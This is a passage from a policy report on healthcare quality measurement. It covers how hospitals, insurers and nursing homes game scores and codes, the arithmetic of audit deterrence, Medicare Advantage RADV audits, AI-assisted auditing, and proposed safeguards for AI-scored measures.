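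Using a single model for every hospital makes the scores less accurate. Suppose two hospitals each give the required care to 75 of 100 patients. The model overlooks the evidence for 3 patients at the first hospital and 9 at the second, where doctors write in terse abbreviations. The hospitals score 72 and 66 for the same care. Several members of the National Quality Forum panel doubted that one model could work everywhere without local tuning. The program owner could tune the model itself, using the same number of checked charts from each hospital, so that no hospital chose which errors to fix. The owner would also have to store a huge number of patient records, which would attract hackers.

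Central scoring would stop hospitals from manipulating the model, but they would still write the notes and choose the patients. No published trial seems to have compared central scoring with hospitals' own scoring.

### Facts the hospital doesn't write

A program owner can base a score on facts that someone else records, such as laboratory results, deaths, other providers' claims and patients' survey answers. This mainly limits documentation inflation. When England stopped paying for certain indicators, hand-typed records of advice fell about five times as much as thyroid testing. In the home health program, agencies' ratings of their own patients rose, while patients' reports of their care did not clearly improve.

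Later claims are independent only if another organization files them. If one health system owns the hospital, the clinics and the home health agency, it writes all three sets of records. AI could add new sources of data. The Forum's panel mentions bedside monitors and recordings of patients describing their symptoms in their own words, although the hospital would still control the recorder.

Independent facts, such as deaths, are often too few or too narrow to support a reliable score. If 10 percent of heart failure patients die under average care, an average hospital with 100 such patients will, by chance alone, record a death rate below 7 percent or above 13 percent in about one year out of four. A score based on deaths also gives hospitals a motive to select patients, and its risk adjustment still depends on diagnoses from providers' records.

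### When an audit deters

Suppose a false diagnosis brings in a gain G, and an auditor finds it with probability p. The provider must then return G and pay a penalty F. Cheating pays as long as

G > p × (G + F)

so an audit removes the profit only if F is at least G × (1 − p) ÷ p. If auditors find half of all false codes, the penalty must equal the gain. If they find one in 20, it must be 19 times the gain. If they only take the money back, cheating pays unless they find every false code.

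The False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, allows courts to triple the government's losses and add a fine for each claim. Even without the fines, tripling the losses removes the expected profit from gaming when the chance of detection is above one in three. But the government must show that the provider knew the claims were false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and many cases end in settlements. Monogram Health, a home health company, agreed to pay $2.4 million over allegations that it inflated diagnosis codes under contracts with two insurers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*). Without knowing how much the company gained and how often such cases come to light, nobody can say whether that sum would deter others.

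Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* that CMS has also proposed making it easier to deny or revoke Medicare enrollment for providers it suspects of fraud. Losing all Medicare income is a far larger penalty than repayment, but the threat is less believable against the only hospital in a county, because patients would suffer too.

The best evidence that audits change behavior comes from Medicare's reviews of whether hospital stays were necessary. Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2024) found that each dollar spent on these audits saved $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from stays hospitals no longer billed for, rather than from money they returned, and Shi found no sign of harm to patients. However, whether a stay was necessary may be easier to judge than whether a patient has a particular illness.

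### Audits of Medicare Advantage

CMS checks the diagnoses private insurers submit through risk adjustment data validation. It selects some of a plan's members and asks for medical records that support each diagnosis the insurer was paid for. How much the insurer could have to repay depends on whether CMS then applies the sample's error rate to members it did not check, which is called extrapolation.

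CMS did not extrapolate in its first audits. It reviewed 37 contracts for 2007 and identified $13.7 million in alleged overpayments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), or about $370,000 per contract.

A hypothetical plan with 50,000 members reports a false diagnosis worth $3,000 for 2,000 of them, which brings in $6 million. A random sample of 200 members would contain about eight of the false diagnoses. CMS used to audit about 60 plans a year and now intends to audit about 550, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software and services to insurers.

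| Plan's expected repayment | Sample only | Extrapolated to all members |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 550 plans audited | $2,600 | $650,000 |
| All plans audited | $24,000 | $6 million |

The plan loses its whole gain only in the last case, and even then it breaks even. It has also had the use of the money for years, because CMS did not issue its methods for auditing 2020 payments until after a court ruling in September 2025.

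That ruling struck down the 2023 rule that allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onward. Humana had sued, and the court agreed that CMS had not followed the required procedure, according to Health Management Associates' *Tending the Embers*. CMS has appealed. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules that CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* gives the example of a $1 billion contract with a 5 percent error rate, for which extrapolation would mean repaying $50 million. The firm also says CMS was already struggling to hire enough medical coders for its audits.

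CMS's 2023 rule also removed an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's own records. Insurers have a real argument for keeping it. Suppose diabetes adds $3,000 to a patient's costs, but one in ten diabetes codes in traditional Medicare is wrong. The average added cost per code is then $2,700, and the formula pays insurers that amount for each code. An insurer with 100 codes, ten of them wrong, receives $270,000, which is exactly the added cost of its 90 patients who have diabetes. If CMS then takes back $2,700 for each wrong code, the insurer is $27,000 short. The argument holds only for insurers whose records are about as inaccurate as traditional Medicare's.

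CMS has largely continued with its expanded audits (Crowell & Moring, *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes*, 2026). In November 2026 it proposed further changes that it estimates could recover an average of about $9 billion for each payment year, and it is taking comments until January 19, 2027 (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). Federal inspectors audited one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan and found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Parduhn, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, 2026).

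Recovering every payment for unsupported diagnoses would not eliminate the coding gap that MedPAC estimates, because auditors check whether the record supports a diagnosis. A plan will pass if it finds more true diagnoses than traditional Medicare does, or if its doctors sign notes in which an AI scribe has included a sentence that supports the diagnosis. As software writes more of the notes, auditors will need evidence from outside them, such as laboratory results or recordings.

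### Schizophrenia in nursing homes

CMS publishes the share of each nursing home's long-stay residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, which can be dangerous for people with dementia. The measure counts toward the home's star rating but leaves out residents with schizophrenia, who may need the drugs. A home can therefore improve its score by recording a schizophrenia diagnosis for a resident it is sedating.

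The New York Times reported in 2021 that about one in nine nursing home residents had a schizophrenia diagnosis, compared with roughly one in 150 people in the general population. People with schizophrenia may be more likely to need a nursing home, so the gap alone does not prove false coding. The health department's inspector general gave stronger evidence in 2022, reporting that the number of residents whom homes listed as having schizophrenia, but whose Medicare claims did not mention it, nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019.

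In January 2023, CMS announced audits of these diagnoses. A home that fails has its rating for quality measures cut to one star for six months. In the formula, F is large because the penalty applies to the whole quality rating rather than to one false code. The chance of detection is also fairly high, because schizophrenia rarely begins in old age and there should be records of earlier treatment. Still, no study with a comparison group appears to have measured how much the audits reduced false diagnoses. The audits could also make homes reluctant to admit people who really have schizophrenia, which would be another case of pressure migration.

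### Auditing with AI

AI can help choose which records auditors read. For 2020 payments, CMS uses two predictive models to find members whose risk scores would probably fall most in an audit. Members are eligible for the sample if either model ranks them in the top quarter of the program, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*. The cutoff was the top tenth for 2018 and 2019. Each contract's sample has 35, 50, 100 or 200 members, depending on how many are eligible.

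Better targeting finds more errors, but it cannot replace extrapolation. Even if all 200 members sampled from the hypothetical plan had a false diagnosis, without extrapolation the plan would repay only $600,000, a tenth of its gain. Because CMS had picked the most suspicious members, it could fairly apply their error rate only to the group from which it drew the sample, not to the whole contract. CMS has not decided whether to extrapolate the 2020 results.

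A model could instead read every member's chart, which would make extrapolation unnecessary. Suppose the 50,000 members have 200,000 paid diagnoses, 2,000 of them false. A model that catches 90 percent of the false diagnoses and wrongly flags 2 percent of the correct ones would flag 1,800 false diagnoses and 3,960 correct ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Human coders would have to check all the flagged diagnoses, but they would review 5,760 instead of 200,000.

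In May 2025, CMS announced a plan to have software flag unsupported diagnoses and human coders verify them. The number of coders would grow from 40 to about 2,000. The 2025 ruling could support challenges to CMS's "non-transparent use of artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*. Secrecy is easier to defend in choosing whom to audit than in setting a score, because the insurer can respond to an audit with the medical record.

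### Ranking insurers by their willingness to game

Auditors could also decide which insurers to examine first. Ranking them by how much illness they report would be a mistake, because some really do have sicker members. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, propose a way to separate the two. They assume that each insurer chooses the share of members it reports as having a disease to maximize

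payment for reported share − λ × cost of (reported share − true share)

Here the deterrence parameter λ is low for an insurer willing to game and high for one that is not. We can't calculate λ because nobody knows the true share, but we can compare insurers by what each would have reported about the same members.

In the paper's example, 5 percent of Insurer A's members have the disease, but A reports 10 percent. At Insurer B, 12 percent have the disease, and B reports about 14 percent. B reports more illness, but A inflates its figure by 5 points and B by less than 2. The formula implies that A would have reported 17 percent for B's members, so A should be audited first. In practice, a model learns how each insurer codes members with given characteristics and predicts what that insurer would have reported for another insurer's members. The method compares every pair of insurers this way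 and ranks them.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 insurers. When members differed greatly between insurers, seven audits guided by the best version of the method found 86 percent of the five worst offenders on average. A method that looks for unusual records found 52 percent, and choosing at random would find 35 percent. The advantage disappeared when insurers had similar members. Ranking by payout alone did worse than chance when the insurers most willing to game had the healthiest members.

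The test on real data is much weaker. Private insurance claims were hard to obtain, so Chang and colleagues used data on 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and treated each US state as if it were an insurer. They ranked the states by how readily providers diagnosed diabetes without complications, then compared that ranking with 104 facts about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of more upcoding. But only one of those five was statistically significant at the usual level, and about five of 104 unrelated facts would reach that level by chance.

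The method also assumes that gaming explains every difference left after accounting for members' recorded characteristics, so better diagnosis would look the same as upcoding. In the real-data test, those characteristics included earlier diagnoses, so an insurer that had inflated its records for years could make its new codes look justified. Chang and colleagues suggest first running the ranking alongside ordinary audits without acting on it, which would show whether the insurers it ranks highest have more unsupported codes.

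### Safeguards for AI-scored measures

Audits check the records that go into a score. An AI-scored measure also needs checks on the model, and the Forum's draft guidance proposes several. The measure's developer would fill in a summary label, a standard form based partly on one from the US Food and Drug Administration. The label would describe the model's purpose, the data behind it, its accuracy for different groups of patients and its known weaknesses. A separate configuration file would list every setting needed to reproduce a run.

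The program owner would set accuracy standards, and each hospital would report its model's results before and after tuning. Comparing the two would show how much tuning changed the score. Developers would also study how providers gamed earlier measures, describe how someone might game the new one, and tell the program owner what to watch for. Publishing a list of weaknesses would help honest hospitals, but consultants could also use it to find ways to game the measure.

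Some panel members wanted a reference data set, meaning records with known correct answers. One cited the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals. Leapfrog gives hospitals invented patients and drug orders based on published medication errors, and hospitals enter them into their ordering software to see whether it responds correctly. A program owner could test a scoring model the same way.

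The direction of the errors would matter as much as the number. Suppose a hospital tunes its model so that it makes four mistakes in 100 test charts, all in the hospital's favor. An unbiased model that made four mistakes would produce that pattern one time in 16, so the owner would need several hundred charts to be confident that the model was biased. A hospital could also use one version of the model for the test and another for its own patients. The owner could catch this by rerunning some of the hospital's real charts with the settings in the configuration file.

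The panel made no formal recommendation on reference data because the use of AI is changing quickly. Its members also disagreed about how to build such a data set. Some favored synthetic records, which protect patients' privacy. Others thought these would miss the complexity of real notes, and a few proposed a mixture. Members worried that the data would quickly become outdated and that running the tests would burden hospitals. They also disagreed about whether to allow only locked models, which always give the same output for the same input. Locked models make scores easier to compare, but some members feared that requiring them would rule out language models and local tuning.

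Premier (2025), a company that runs quality measurement programs, asked for a stricter test in which an adversarial outside team compares the model's results with a baseline without knowing which came from the model. Blinding would remove a weakness of the San Diego trial, whose reviewers appear not to have worked blind. The stricter test would cost more and need independent evaluators, who do not exist yet. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH) wants broad testing at rural and other kinds of hospitals before CMS requires its new digital measures. Similar testing would make sense for AI scoring.

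None of these safeguards has been tested against hospitals with money at stake. They address manipulation of the model, and the cross-checks could also expose some false notes. But they would not reveal which patients a hospital had turned away.

### Smaller payments

A program owner can also weaken the incentive to game by paying less per point. In the simple model of manipulation costs, a provider inflates its score in proportion to the payment per point. If a hospital inflates its score by 2 points when each point pays $10,000, it collects $20,000 in unearned money. At $5,000 a point, it inflates the score by 1 point and collects $5,000. Halving the payment per point therefore cuts the unearned money by three-quarters, whichever of the three responses the hospital uses.

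Smaller payments may also reduce real improvement. If improvement responds to payment size in the same way as gaming, smaller payments reduce both and leave the proportion unchanged. The proportion improves only if gaming has a large fixed cost, such as new software, that a small payment would not cover. Norton found that even small rewards were associated with larger improvements, which suggests that a program owner may lose little by reducing large rewards. But even with penalties of at most 2 percent, dialysis facilities still lost patients who lowered their scores.

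Under pay for reporting, providers earn the same amount for submitting data whatever the results, though hospitals may still care about their reputations if the results become public. The Forum suggests it as one way to try out an AI-scored measure before payment depends on it. Such a trial can show whether the model reads charts correctly, but not how well it resists gaming, because hospitals have little reason to game it until their scores affect what they are paid.

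### Patients who leave

Rules can also forbid providers to drop patients. Federal rules let dialysis facilities discharge patients against their will only for certain reasons, such as nonpayment or seriously disruptive behavior. Yet patients who lowered their facility's score were more likely to switch facilities. Such rules can't easily stop a facility from offering a patient inconvenient hours or suggesting that another clinic would suit them better.

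Changing the calculation may work better, because it removes the reward for dropping a patient. Medicare could keep patients in their old facility's score for six months after they move. The facility in the earlier example, which went from 94 to 100 percent by losing three patients, would then stay at 94 percent unless the patients' new facility improved their treatment. The readmissions penalty already works somewhat like this, since a readmission counts against the first hospital even if the patient returns to a different one.

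The rule would be unfair to a facility whose patient moved across the country, so it would need exceptions, which facilities could try to exploit. It also would not protect patients a facility never accepted. To find them, Medicare would have to compare each facility's new patients with everyone nearby who started dialysis. It could do this for most patients using its own claims.
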